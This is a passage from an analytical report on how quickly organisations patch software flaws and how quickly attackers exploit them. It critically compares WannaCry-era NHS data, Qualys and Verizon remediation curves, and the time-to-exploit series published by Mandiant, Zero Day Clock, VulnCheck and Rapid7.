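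The other 46 trusts reported no infection. Some had shut down their email and computers as a precaution because central advice did not reach them in time, and others relied on records held by an infected trust. A trust that had patched every machine would still have faced this kind of disruption if its neighbours had not patched theirs.

NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had twice asked the trusts to install the patch, first on 17 March, three days after its release, and again on 28 April. Obsolete software was not the main cause, since most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Only about 5% of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting.

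The failure was largely organisational. NHS Digital could advise trusts but not compel them to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had followed the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts that volunteered, and none had passed. It concluded that trusts overestimated their readiness and generally had not seen a cyber attack as a danger to patients. Automatic updating like that on a home computer had limited relevance, because each trust was responsible for its own systems and timetable.

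It is harder to explain why some trusts escaped. The National Audit Office found no clear relation between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership, though those inspections had not focused on computer security. Infected trusts tended to be large, with 23 of the 34 employing more than the median number of staff. Some trusts told auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. A worm is also more likely to find an unpatched machine on a large network, so size alone does not show that the infected trusts patched more slowly.

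Luck also played a part. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which NHS England believes the worm reached earlier in the day, before the kill switch was active. Systems at another 21 trusts tried to contact the kill-switch domain but never locked. Some of these trusts may have been investigating the attack, while others were probably infected after the kill switch was active. At least 34 trusts were therefore exposed.

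By the evening of Sunday 14 May, after a weekend of emergency work, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches, which Microsoft had published 61 days earlier. The auditors said trusts could also have protected themselves without the patches by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly.

NotPetya, another destructive worm, followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch and more than six weeks after WannaCry had drawn worldwide attention to the flaw. It used the same flaw, along with stolen login details that let it move from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. Its first victims received it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. F-Secure's *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at billions of dollars.

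### Five outbreaks compared

| Worm | Patch | Outbreak | Days between | Computers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 | 359,000 in 14 hours |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | at least 75,000 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | at least 100,000, possibly millions |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 29 | 5 to 13 million after a year |
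| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 | more than 200,000 |

The delay between patch and outbreak did not fall steadily over these 16 years. A straight line fitted to the five delays slopes downwards by about 1.7 days a year, but without Slammer it slopes upwards by about 1.9, so the five cases show no consistent trend. Some of the dates are also debatable. The first version of Code Red appeared 24 days after the patch, and the second, more successful version of Conficker appeared 67 days after its patch.

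The last column doesn't measure progress any better. Researchers counted Code Red's victims over hours and Conficker's over a year, and WannaCry's total depends on when somebody found the kill switch. The number of infected computers also doesn't indicate the harm. Conficker infected millions and did comparatively little with them, while WannaCry infected a small fraction of that number and closed parts of hospitals.

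A more basic problem is that the table includes only flaws exploited by successful worms. It excludes flaws that nearly everyone patched within a week and flaws that nobody attacked. If automatic updates and firewalls had prevented nine out of ten possible outbreaks after 2004, the table would list only the tenth and would look the same as it does now. It therefore cannot show whether defences improved, or how often leaving a flaw unpatched for a month leads to disaster.

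Conditions for worms do seem to have got worse. The Rendon Group recounts that when the Conficker patch came out, security specialists meeting near Washington regarded the flaw as the first in Windows for several years that really suited a worm. Better software or the default firewall could explain why such flaws had become scarce. Attackers were not necessarily doing less damage, because many had turned to quieter ways of making money, such as spam and stealing bank details.

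The delays also depend on when someone chose to attack. Public exploit code preceded Blaster by 16 days, Conficker by 25 days and WannaCry by about four weeks. Writing exploits faster could not have shortened these intervals, because the exploit already existed when they began. The time went into building the worm or deciding to release it, and the dates alone don't show how much went to each.

Exploits themselves did seem to arrive sooner. Mador and colleagues date the first known exploit to 11 days after the patch for Blaster, four days after for Sasser in 2004, two days after for Zotob in 2005, and 11 days before the patch for Conficker. The interval fell each time, but the list has the same selection bias, because it covers only four worms memorable enough for Microsoft's responders to compare.

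Attackers had been exploiting the Conficker flaw for two months before a patch was available, so it is dangerous to treat the shortest delay in the table, 26 days, as a safe period for testing a patch.

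## How quickly deployed systems are patched, 2002 to 2026

Worm outbreaks show how owners responded to the few flaws that attackers chose. Security firms that scan their customers' networks can track thousands of flaws, most of them never used by a worm, so their records are a better guide to ordinary patching. Yet published figures for how long owners take to patch range from nine days to most of a year. Some of the variation reflects real differences between machines, but much of it comes from how each study treats machines still unpatched when it ended.

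### Averages that leave out unpatched machines

In an invented example, an organisation has ten machines that share a flaw. Four receive the patch on day 10. Two others disappear from the scans on day 20, unpatched when last seen. Two more receive the patch on day 30, and the last two still lack it when the study ends on day 60.

The usual statistic is the mean time to remediate, which is the average delay for patched machines only. If four of ten machines are patched after 10 days, two after 30 days, and four remain unpatched, the mean is (4 × 10 + 2 × 30) / 6, or about 17 days. A manager who saw that number might assume that most machines were safe by day 17, when six of the ten were still exposed.

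The standard estimator that Nappa and colleagues used, called Kaplan-Meier, works as follows. For each day on which owners patch any machines, let d be the number they patch and n the number that were unpatched and under observation just beforehand. The estimated exposed share is then

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

with one factor for each patching day up to day t.

| Day | Event | Unpatched and observed beforehand | Factor | Estimated exposed share |
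|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 patched | 10 | 1 − 4/10 | 60% |
| 20 | 2 lost from view | 6 | none | 60% |
| 30 | 2 patched | 4 | 1 − 2/4 | 30% |
| 60 | study ends, 2 still open | 2 | none | 30% |

The estimate first reaches 50% or less on day 30, so the half-life is 30 days, nearly twice the average over patched machines.

Only two machines were known to be unpatched at the end, but the estimated share still unpatched is 30% because the method assumes that the two lost machines were patched at the same rate as the four that remained in view, half of which received the patch. This assumption can be wrong. If the owner patched both lost machines as soon as they disappeared, the true half-life was 20 days. If the owner never patched them, the half-life was still 30 days, but 40% of the machines remained exposed.

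Jay Jacobs of the Cyentia Institute, a firm that analyses security data, made the same comparison with real records. From 3.6 billion observations of hundreds of organisations, supplied by the security firm Kenna, he sampled 1,000 flaws on particular machines. Owners had fixed 750 and left 250 open. For the fixed flaws alone, the mean time to fix was 70 days and the median was 20. Counting the open flaws as fixed on the day they were last seen raised the mean to 108 days and the median to 24. A Kaplan-Meier estimate showed about 36% of flaws still open after three months.

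The mean repair time for the whole sample could not be calculated because the longest record was still open. Even a half-life can be calculated only if the curve falls to 50%, which does not always happen. Jacobs also points out that averages depend on how long a study lasts. Six months of records cannot include a repair that took two years, so organisations with short records appear to patch faster than they do.

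### The record before 2021

Gerhard Eschelbeck, then Qualys's chief technology officer, calculated the company's earliest half-lives using customers' scans from 2002 onwards. His first study, in 2003, gave critical flaws a half-life of 30 days. By 2005 it was 19 days on internet-facing machines and 48 days on internal machines, and less severe flaws took longer. Kandek's half-life of 29.5 days for 2008 lies between those values. Owners had not necessarily become slower, because scanning a larger proportion of internal machines would have raised a combined figure anyway. All of these customers had paid for a scanner, so they were probably more careful than the average owner.

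Network scans are poor at finding flaws in browsers and document readers. Nappa and colleagues instead used records from security software on 8.4 million computers, covering five years and 1,593 flaws in ten desktop programs. Programs that updated themselves had a significantly shorter median time to patch, as did computers belonging to security analysts. The study also showed that counting a program as patched does not mean the flaw is gone from the computer, because two programs sometimes contained the same flawed code. Their makers released the patches up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11, and many owners updated only one of the programs.

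The fastest response in the older record was to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public on 7 April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimates that it initially affected 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites. Two days after disclosure, 11% were still vulnerable, or between a fifth and just under half of those initially affected. In Rescorla's study of an OpenSSL flaw in 2002, 77% of servers were still vulnerable after a week. But patching for Heartbleed again levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the popular sites remained vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

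Heartbleed is a poor guide to how quickly ordinary flaws are patched, since it made national news and the sites in the sample had large audiences and often professional staff. In an experiment with 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable, operators whom the researchers had notified were nearly 50% more likely to patch than those they had not yet contacted. The national programmes against Conficker had no visible effect of this kind, perhaps because the Heartbleed notices reached people whose job was to run servers.

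The third volume of Kenna and Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, published in 2019, found that a typical organisation closed about one in ten of its open flaws in a month, and that size made little difference. Large organisations had more staff, but also more machines.

None of these studies can be used to judge how quickly owners patch in 2026, because software, scanning tools and the number of published flaws have all changed since they were done.

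### Flaws that attackers were known to be using

CISA began its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in November 2021. Studies of KEVs cover the patches that owners had most reason to install quickly. The best-known series of these studies comes from the American telecommunications company Verizon, whose yearly report on data breaches uses data from almost a hundred contributors.

In 2024 Verizon found that organisations took 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of their critical known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, reported in its *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2024) that 85% were still unpatched after 30 days. Exponential patching with a half-life of 55 days would have left 69% unpatched by then, so owners started slowly and sped up in the second month, possibly because many waited for reports of an attack, as a quarter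 of Rescorla's server owners had done in 2002.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the latest in the series, covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Organisations fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to full patching rose from 32 to 43 days. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) reports that the sample included more than 13,000 organisations and that the median number of KEVs an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

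The rise from 32 to 43 days probably exaggerates the change. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 32 days was the median for perimeter devices such as firewalls. A summary of the report by GreyNoise (2025), a firm that monitors internet scanning and attacks, gives a median of 38 days for all KEVs. If that is right, the like-for-like increase was five days, not eleven. The fall in full remediation does not have this problem, because GreyNoise gives 38% for all KEVs and 54% for perimeter devices.

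The 43-day median has a second problem. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEVs, there was probably no day by which they had fixed half, so the median must cover only the cases they finished. Jacobs distrusts this kind of statistic. Such a median can even improve when organisations complete fewer repairs, if the cases that drop out are the slow ones. Here both the median and the completed share got worse, so some deterioration is likely.

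Full remediation is also a strict standard, since an organisation misses it if even one affected machine remains unpatched. Suppose each affected machine has a 91% chance of receiving the patch, independently of the others. An organisation with 10 affected machines would have a 39% chance of patching them all, and one with 14 would have a 27% chance. The full remediation rate in this hypothetical case falls by about as much as it did in Verizon's data, although each machine is still as likely to receive its patch. Real machines in one organisation aren't independent, because the same team often looks after all of them, but growth in the number of affected machines could still account for part of the fall in Verizon's data.

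The share of security gaps that get fixed can be much higher than the share of organisations that fix all their gaps. In an example from outside patching, Verizon followed suppliers of services to other organisations whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication. They fixed half of the individual gaps within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed every gap they had.

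### The survival curves

Verizon worked with Qualys to count individual machines, using just over a billion records that Qualys customers supplied over four yearly cycles, each running from November to October. Each record is an instance, meaning one flaw on one machine. Day 0 is the day CISA listed the flaw, and Qualys counts instances already patched by then as fixed on day 0. The extended results are in an appendix to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026).

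| Days after listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% open | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The report gives no half-lives, but interpolating between day 7 and day 28 puts them at roughly 21, 17, 12 and 17 days. Patching sped up for two years, then slowed to about its 2022–23 pace. The first cycle is a weak starting point because CISA had just created the list and organisations were still learning to use it.

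The latest figure of 17 days cannot be compared directly with the 30 days of 2003, because the older figure covers critical flaws in general and was not measured from a public warning that attackers were already at work. In any case, the tail has changed less than the half-life. The last two values in the bottom row, 5% and 9%, are within the range where Kandek's curve levelled off in 2008.

### Whether defenders slowed down

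Qualys and Verizon both say that defenders kept patching at the same pace despite a larger workload. The number of vulnerability instances grew by 78% in the latest cycle, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Owners closed 480.2 million of them, 68% more than the year before, and the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, compares this to an engine running at the same speed under a growing load. Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, said in a presentation that patching faster had become impossible (IT Brew, *By the numbers*, 2026).

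Owners plainly did more work, but it is less clear that they worked as fast. The nine-day median omits instances that nobody fixed, a limitation of such figures that Qualys warns about in its appendix. Qualys presents the fall in the average over fixed instances, from 32.0 to 23.6 days, as an improvement. But the newest cycle has had the least time to accumulate slow repairs, so its average would be lower even if nobody had sped up.

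The survival curves avoid the first of these problems, and they show a smaller share of instances closed at every milestone in 2024–25 than in 2023–24. Part of the reason is that owners patched a smaller share before CISA listed the flaw. This share fell from 16.6% to 12.1%, although the number of instances patched early rose 30% to 63.7 million. Excluding those instances from both years, about 32% were still open at day 28 in 2023–24 and 40% in 2024–25. Owners therefore also closed a smaller share of the remaining instances in the weeks after a listing, and the fall in early patching explains only a small part of the change by day 28.

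Some of the delay may have come before anybody knew which machines were affected. Qualys also measures patching from the time a scan first finds the flaw on a machine. Measured that way, the share still open after seven days rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%, compared with a rise from 60.0% to 68.1% when measured from CISA's listing. So owners were only slightly slower to act in the first week after a scan found the flaw. The larger rise in the measure from CISA's listing suggests that scans were finding more of the instances late, which could happen if organisations scanned less promptly or began scanning neglected machines for the first time.

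The biggest weakness in the capacity explanation is that it does not fit the year before. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24 the number of instances grew by 145%, compared with 78% the following year, yet the share open at day 28 fell from 35% to 27%. Growing load alone therefore cannot explain why patching later got worse. Organisations may have had spare capacity in 2023–24 and used it up, or the later flaws may have affected products that are harder to patch, but the yearly totals do not show which.

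Instances are also an imperfect measure of work. A single cumulative Windows update can close several listed flaws on a computer, and an administrator can send it to thousands of computers at once. A flaw in an industrial controller may produce only one instance but take weeks of planning to fix. Qualys attributes the growth in its records mainly to more exposures per organisation, but acknowledges that its coverage also broadened. Verizon's count of distinct flaws at the median organisation rose less, by 45%. That is still a substantial increase, and somebody has to assess each new flaw even if the update is easy.

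The evidence supports a "speed of light" that limits the proportion of instances organisations fix in the first week, not the number. Measured from detection, owners closed between 36.5% and 41.7% of instances within seven days in all four cycles, while the total grew almost eightfold. If a fixed number of staff hours had been the only constraint, that proportion would have fallen sharply. Kenna and Cyentia's finding that large and small organisations closed similar proportions in a month is consistent with this. Qualys blames testing, approval and change windows, the scheduled periods when an organisation allows changes to its systems. These would slow first-week fixes by about the same amount regardless of the number of instances.

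This limit on patching speed depends on how organisations choose to work. Verio upgraded its servers in bulk in 2002, and popular websites fixed most of their Heartbleed exposure within days. Abbasi argues that more staff, better tools and improved processes cannot close the gap, and that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. But Qualys's own curves show two years of improvement under the existing model, from 2022 to 2024, so the claim that only a new model can help goes beyond the data. Automation could still plausibly speed up patching in the first week, provided that system owners trust it not to break anything.

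Qualys calls the remaining 9% structural because the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between days 280 and 364, compared with 1.3 points in the previous cycle. Some of this flattening may be due to censoring, since an appendix published in May 2026 cannot include a full year of observations for a flaw that CISA listed in October 2025. If Qualys counts an instance as open at day 364 because it was open when last seen, the open share will level off whether or not owners have stopped patching.

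The published counts are consistent with that explanation. In the latest cycle, 47.3 million instances were open at day 364 and 47.1 million at the end of observation. In each earlier cycle, the number at the end was at least 29% below the number at day 364, so owners had continued to close old instances after a year. Qualys believes that short observation makes the tail look slightly better than it is, but the direction of the error is uncertain without knowing exactly how Qualys treats these cases. The first few weeks of the curve are more reliable than its end.

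AI is unlikely to have caused the deterioration in 2024–25. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. They show how organisations were coping shortly before AI began adding large numbers of newly discovered flaws to those already awaiting patches.

### Why the published figures differ

Five figures from discussions of patching speed can be compared by what event starts the measured period, what event ends it, and whether unfinished cases count.

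| Time | From | Until | Unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | detection | median repair of one flaw on one machine (Qualys, 2024–25) | left out |
| about 17 days | CISA listing | half of instances closed (interpolated from Qualys, 2024–25) | included |
| 43 days | detection | median full repair across an organisation (Verizon, 2024–25) | probably left out |
| 55 days | patch release | half of critical KEVs fixed (Verizon, 2022–23) | included |
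| 209 days | not stated | average repair of 17 perimeter-device flaws (Tenable, 2025) | not stated |

The 209-day mean comes from Scott Caveza, an engineer at Tenable, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation*. Verizon's median for the same 17 flaws was 32 days. A median and a mean can differ this much when most owners act within weeks and a minority take a year or more. Writers often confuse the two. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, calls Verizon's 43-day median a mean, for example. The median better shows an owner how long a typical repair takes, while the mean gives more weight to the old devices that attackers may still find months later.

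The choice of starting date can matter just as much. Qualys reports that organisations took an average of 137 days after disclosure to patch one flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program. Counted from when attackers first had a working exploit, the average is 247 days. In 2022–23, Verizon found 85% of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) unpatched 30 days after a patch was released, while Qualys found 35% of instances unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability. CISA can list a vulnerability weeks or months after the patch is released, so some owners in the Qualys study had much longer than 28 days to act. The two studies also counted different things, and the published figures do not show how much of the 50-point difference comes from this and how much from the starting dates.

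The Qualys report gives two figures for the share of instances still open after about three months. The main part says about 12% were open after 90 days in 2025, while the appendix gives 20.6% after 91 days. The main part uses calendar years and describes its sample as critical known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), while the appendix covers all KEVs from November to October. The choice of flaws is a more likely explanation for the gap of almost nine percentage points than the different time windows, which Qualys says may produce slight differences. The appendix is the safer source because it sets out its method and limits.

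Other differences are real, because some products are patched faster than others. In the Kenna data, owners fixed flaws in Google and Microsoft products fastest, which Jacobs links to automatic updates for Chrome and Windows. Flaws in SAP's business software took far longer. Qualys found a median of 232 days to patch a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, the operating system of many network routers and switches, where an update can interrupt everybody's connection. An average that combines laptops with such equipment describes neither, and it changes with the mix of devices even if every owner patches at the same speed as before.

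The Qualys curves come closer than any of these averages to measuring the share of machines exposed when an attack begins, because CISA lists a flaw once somebody is already exploiting it. In 2024–25, about 86% of instances were still unpatched on the day of listing, and 68% were a week later.

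## How quickly attackers exploit published flaws, 2018 to 2026

Published figures for time-to-exploit, the attackers' delay, differ even more than those for patching. For 2025, one average is −7 days, meaning that attacks began before the patch, and one median is 120 days. The publishers start and stop counting at different events and choose different flaws.

### Four measures of the delay

Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, calculates the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. The average was 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary on a research network's website. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*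 gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig, shows a much steeper fall. Its median delay fell from 771 days for 2018 to 84 days for 2021, six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median time to exploitation of 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%, so attackers got faster by the median but not by this share. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), from another security firm, reports a median that fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025.

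All four cover only flaws known to have been exploited, a small minority of those published. They differ in other ways. The Clock, for example, starts counting when a flaw appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US government adds details to CVE entries.

| Series | From | Until | Flaws included | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | patch release | first reported exploitation | exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks, in recent samples only those disclosed in the period | negative delays |
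| Zero Day Clock | publication in the NVD | first confirmed exploitation, or public exploit code for some older flaws | about 3,500 exploited flaws, grouped by the year in the CVE number | delays of zero or less; anything below −180 days left out |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | earliest evidence of exploitation | every flaw added to VulnCheck's list in the period, whatever its age | included if exploited on or before publication |
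| Rapid7 | publication | listing by CISA | flaws scoring 7 to 10 out of 10 for severity, published in the year and later listed | usually a short positive delay, since the listing follows publication |

### Mandiant's average and its zero-days

A mean delay can be negative only if it includes attacks that came before the patch. If Mandiant had left zero-days out of the early averages and added them later, the reported mean would have fallen even if attackers had behaved the same way.

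Mandiant's samples contained zero-days from the start. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) analysed 60 flaws that attackers had exploited or that had received a CVE number between January 2018 and September 2019. Of these, 58% were zero-days, and attackers first exploited the other 42% after the patch. The zero-day share was 61 to 62% in later samples and 70% in 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Help Net Security describes the average time to exploit as covering exploitation before or after a patch. It also gives the growing share of zero-days as one reason the average fell to five days, which makes sense only if the average includes them.

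It is not entirely clear how Mandiant treated extreme values in its 2018–19 average. Two of the 60 flaws had CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012, and the first known attacks on them came in 2019. If those delays were eight years and six years, they alone would add 85 days to the mean, more than the entire reported average of 63 days. Either long negative delays offset them, or Mandiant dropped some outliers or used a somewhat different sample.

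Those two old flaws also show that Mandiant changed how it chose its samples. The first sample could include a flaw of any age, provided that attackers exploited it during the period. The samples for 2021–22 and 2023 contained only flaws disclosed in those years. The 2023 study was out by October 2024, when *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) announced it on a Google security forum, so every flaw in the study must have had a delay of less than two years. Some of the fall from 63 days to five therefore comes from the change in selection.

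The rising share of zero-days explains some more of the drop. If every zero-day counted as a delay of zero and the average for other flaws stayed the same, a rise in the zero-day share from 62% to 70% would lower the mean delay from 32 days to 25. The effect is larger if zero-days count as negative delays.

Among flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch, the early pace hardly changed between 2018–19 and 2023. In the 2018–19 sample, attackers exploited 12% of all the flaws within a week of the patch and 27% within a month, or about 29% and 64% of those that were not zero-days. For 2023, CPO Magazine gives 29% and 56%. The two samples contained only 25 and 41 such flaws, so the percentages are rough, but they do not look like a twelvefold acceleration. CPO Magazine says exploitation was faster in 2023 than in prior years, which may be true of the years between the two samples.

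Long delays had become rare by 2023. Attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of the exploited flaws in earlier samples, but only two of those in the 2023 sample. That count may be too low, because long delays take the longest to observe.

The average turned negative in 2024, when the number of zero-days fell by more than a fifth, so a surge in zero-days was not the cause either. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* reports that Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group puts the yearly total between 60 and 100 for the past five years. The cause may be that the sample included fewer late exploitations, or that attackers had used some zero-days for longer before anybody noticed. For example, a single zero-day used for 300 days before its patch lowers the mean of 100 flaws by three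 days.

Mandiant's dating method, by contrast, almost certainly makes the published delays longer than the true ones. Mandiant uses the first reported exploitation, and when a victim or researcher gives only a vague date, such as mid-July, it assumes the latest plausible day. This applies to every year, so it does not explain the trend.

### The Zero Day Clock and its critics

Zero Day Clock's dataset contains just over 3,500 flaws with confirmed exploitation, about 1.5% of the roughly 235,000 published since 2018. *The Signatories*, the page that explains its method, describes a yearly median and a yearly mean that leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of delays. The trimmed means listed in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) fell from 2.3 years for 2018 to ten months for 2021, 53 days for 2024, 21.5 days for 2025 and −23 hours for 2026.

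Jericho, in *Zero Day Clock*, welcomes the project but thinks the chart mostly reflects skewed data. Jericho has long experience in this area but also a commercial interest, because Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database of flaws that competes with the Clock's main source, VulnCheck.

Much of the skew would come from the starting year. In 2018 hardly anyone kept a systematic record of which flaws attackers were exploiting. VulnCheck did not exist until 2021, and CISA began its list in November of that year. CISA publishes the date it lists a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. For a flaw published in July 2018 and included when the list opened, the recorded delay would be about 1,200 days, even if attackers had used it within a week of publication.

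The Clock partly corrects for this by using the date exploit code was published as the end point for flaws from before 2022 where exploitation records are thin. These dates make up 19% of its end points. But publishing exploit code is a different event from attacking someone with it, so the figures for the early and late years do not measure quite the same thing.

Older studies also make 771 days look far too long as a description of attackers in 2018:

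- Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker’s First-Mover Advantage* used flaws from three months in late 2017 and found a median of 5.5 days until an exploit was available.
- Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to CVE entries. Their writers had published 14% before the patch and 50% within a month after it.
- Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 notable flaws from 2022 and found a median of one day to exploitation. The Clock's trimmed mean for that year is 8.6 months.

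None of these is a random sample of exploited flaws, and the first two concern exploit code. Flaws become notable partly because attackers use them quickly, so Rapid7's median is probably too short for exploited flaws in general. Even so, fast exploitation was clearly a familiar problem when the Clock's averages were still many months long.

Jericho also objects that the site defined the delay inconsistently, with one page ending it at confirmed exploitation and another when an exploit became available. Zero Day Clock had earlier described a method that used the earliest date from any of its sources, including the creation date of a public code repository with a demonstration exploit, and that set negative delays to zero when calculating medians. The site has since settled on confirmed exploitation and stopped using the repository dates. This is an improvement, but figures quoted early in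 2026 may not be comparable with later ones. Jericho saw an average of 1.6 days for 2026, and by August Gerlach was quoting −23 hours.

The start dates are also a problem, because CVE records do not contain the day a flaw first became public and the NVD often publishes its entry later. Tenable's *Cyber Risk Lurks in the Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* reports an average lag of 15.2 days among flaws from 2024 and 2025 that the company's products cover. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and releases the patch on day 0, attackers strike on day 10, and the NVD entry appears on day 15. The Clock would record a delay of −5 days and count the flaw as a zero-day, although owners had had ten days to install the patch.

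For 2024 the Clock counted 320 zero-days, compared with 89 in VulnDB and 78 in Google's tally. Some of the difference arises because the Clock also includes flaws first attacked on the day they were published, and Google acknowledges that it may not see every case. But a count more than three times as high as either of the others suggests that many of the Clock's zero-days were flaws with a patch already available. Jericho concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. The site now explains how to reproduce its calculations from the source databases.

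Errors in the early years matter most when somebody extends the trend into the future. The earlier version of the Clock fitted the yearly medians with the curve

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b(year − 2018)),

where TTE is the time-to-exploit and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* (2026) passed on the site's forecast that the delay would shrink to one minute, which Jericho dates to 2028. The steepness of such a curve depends heavily on its first few points, which here are the least reliable. A curve of this form also approaches zero without ever crossing it, so it cannot describe an average that is already negative.

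TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports a similar fall, from an average of 745 days to 44 in about five years. This is only weak support for the Clock unless whoever compiled the average recorded first attacks as they happened instead of reconstructing them later.

### Why VulnCheck's two figures disagree

VulnCheck groups flaws by the date it added them to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A ten-year-old flaw that attackers exploit for the first time therefore counts in the year that exploitation becomes known. The delay before exploitation varied widely among the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026.

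| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
|---|---|
| on or before the day of publication | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 32% |
| more than a year after | 30% |

VulnCheck's two figures can both be right. The median, which is the delay for the flaw in the middle of the ranking, can fall from 120 days to 80 while the earliest group shrinks, as long as enough of the longer delays get shorter. Neither figure describes attackers in general. For more than 60% of these flaws, an owner who patched within a month of publication did so before the first known attack.

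A median of this kind also depends on how many new flaws are published. In a hypothetical case, each half-year, attackers start exploiting 1% of the flaws published in that half-year and 1% of those published in the previous one. If the number of published flaws is constant, half of the newly exploited flaws are from the current half-year. If the number published rises by 45% from one half-year to the next, that share rises to 59%, and attackers appear faster although their behaviour has not changed. The actual number of published flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%.

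Growth cannot fully explain the shorter median, because it should also have raised the number of very early exploitations, which barely changed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, close to the counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The mix of software on the list has also changed. Content management systems, the programs behind many websites, made up a third of the additions in early 2026, a larger share than before, and many of these were WordPress add-ons. Security firms that specialise in WordPress had begun assigning CVE numbers to such add-ons in bulk, so the figures now include attacks that would previously have gone uncounted.

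Garrity's 31-day count is the fairest comparison in any of the four series because it gives nearly every flaw the same time to be attacked. Only those published in the last weeks before the cutoff had less. VulnCheck's ratios imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in the half-year, so attackers exploited roughly 0.6% of them within a month. Dividing the 2025 count by the smaller number of flaws published in the previous half-year gives about 0.8%. A new flaw had become slightly less likely to be attacked early, but defenders faced the same number of early attacks.

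Garrity cites both the 80-day median and the 23% of flaws exploited by the day of publication to explain a CISA directive that recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. The 23% is a better reason for a three-day deadline than the median, which is much longer than three days.

### Rapid7's "predictive window"

Rapid7 measures the time until CISA lists a flaw, so its median would fall if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers were no quicker. Rapid7 also reports that the number of severe flaws exploited in the year they were published rose from seven in 2022 to 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The 2022 figure is hard to believe, because Rapid7's own study of that year found that attackers exploited 28 of 50 notable flaws within a week of disclosure. Some of those 28 may fall outside the later report's definition, but it is unlikely that three-quarters of them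 do. The twentyfold growth between 2022 and 2025 therefore probably comes largely from changes in recording.

Rapid7 also argues that attackers now exploit flaws almost at once after a warning that they are likely to be exploited, so defenders have lost the time they had to respond. Its evidence is the number of flaws that had no known exploitation despite a score of at least 0.7 out of 1 from a public system that forecasts exploitation. That number fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025.

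Increased exploitation explains at most a little more than a quarter of the decline in high-scoring, unexploited flaws. That group shrank by 273, while the number of exploited flaws rose by only 75. Average scores for severe flaws also fell sharply in 2025, so most of the flaws missing from the group had probably received lower scores.

### Exploitations that have not happened yet

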